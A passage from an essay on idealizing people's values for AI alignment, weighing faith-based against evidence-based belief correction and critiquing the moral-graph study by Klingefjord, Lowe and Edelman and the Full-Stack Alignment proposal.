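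| God will act on her obedience (Ruth) | Replace | Keep | Keep |
| Prayer helps the dead (the widow) | Replace | Keep | Keep |

The last two columns are identical because the evidence rule replaces everything the faith rule replaces, and more, so the corrections they share are those of the faith rule. An atheist could fairly complain that using only the shared corrections adopts his opponent's rule by default.

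The cautious idealizer can reply that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to overwrite a belief, and that the person can still give it up later. This works well for the widow, who loses little by praying for another year, but less well for Ruth, who may die by morning without having had the chance to reconsider. The idealizer could instead treat the disputed beliefs as open and report both of Ruth's possible wishes, which is more accurate but doesn't tell her doctor what to do.

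The idealizer also needs a standard for what counts as "reasonable". Suppose a man's rule protects everything he learns in dreams from correction. If she accepts the rule, she may be unable to correct even his belief about a syringe. If she excludes it, she has used a test of reasonableness that he would reject. Excluding it seems acceptable, since even he presumably checks a dream about the time of his train against the timetable. It is much harder to exclude either of Ruth's rules without taking sides.

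Partial correction can also take someone further from what he would want if he knew everything. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of dying from his disease if it is left untreated, and a 1% chance of dying from the operation that cures it. He thinks the risks are 50% and 10%, so he chooses the operation, as he would if he knew the truth. He got the 10% figure from a prophecy that he trusts on faith. The only correction that both rules make is from 50% to 5%. If only that correction is made, he compares 5% with 10% and refuses an operation that he would have wanted both before any correction and after a complete one.

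### Asking 500 Americans which changes were wise

The person who has changed isn't the only possible judge of the change. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked other people. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT:

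- a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do;
- a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework;
- someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed the participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and summarized each person's answer on a "values card". GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a character moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the character had become wiser.

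Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value wiser than an old one if someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in a given situation. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one or balance it against other concerns. In one story, a person who wanted to instill discipline realizes that the aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can be a better way to reach it. If most participants agreed that a change was a gain in wisdom, the researchers linked the two values in what they call a moral graph.

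The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle, in which a chain of supposed gains led back to its starting point. Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had a fair final position.

The design avoids the trouble with Ruth because the judges hadn't undergone the changes they were judging, so nobody's approval of their own conversion counts. The method also seems able to identify relevant experience. The value most common among women who had had or considered an abortion rose in the ranking as more judgments came in, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

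But GPT-4 wrote the stories, and the researchers designed its prompts to make each change look like a plausible gain. They acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A good test would be to give other participants a story in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline and see whether they also call that change wiser. The near absence of cycles is weak evidence that the participants share an ordering of values, because the graph covers at most 100 of the 3,570 possible pairs among 85 values. A consistent bias in GPT-4's stories could also produce a consistent order.

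Klingefjord and colleagues got the 89% figure by asking whether the position was fair. In an appendix, they take it to show that people whose values lost endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, but someone can think the position fair and still prefer their own value.

One interview shows how much sorting took place before anyone judged a story. A Christian participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion is murder. The chatbot turned her answers into a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that other religions are false and she couldn't encourage anyone to follow them. The chatbot tried twice to reassure her, and she then accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". That condition doesn't appear on the card printed in the study. The winning value in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored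 personal growth", which emphasizes a person's own conscience and relationship with her faith.

The researchers see this as progress from an ideological slogan to the value behind it. But she took the slogan as a statement of fact, and it was her reason for holding the value. The process set that claim aside and kept an attitude that a Muslim or a Buddhist could share. A believer in religious tolerance would probably have sorted her answers the same way, but a missionary would not.

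*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) accepts that anyone who corrects preferences has to rely on outside judgments. It therefore proposes stating openly what form a value can take, much as a grammar determines what counts as a sentence without dictating what people say.

It also suggests a test for changes of value. A new value counts as better if it improves on the old one from the holder's point of view, for example by repairing an error or omission. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person she is talking to, which explains when each matters. The test is more demanding than approval at the end if she has to recognize each improvement before she makes it. An altruist could then refuse to read the novel that would make him an egoist, because he sees no error in his altruism for it to repair.

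The test works less well where people disagree about what an error is. Suppose Ruth moves from obeying the Governing Body to following her own conscience. A liberal Christian would say she has added something her faith lacked, and an elder would say she has abandoned her faith. Ruth might agree with either, depending on who talks her through the change. Edelman and colleagues leave open how anyone could reliably tell whether an AI in that role was helping a person think or subtly manipulating them.
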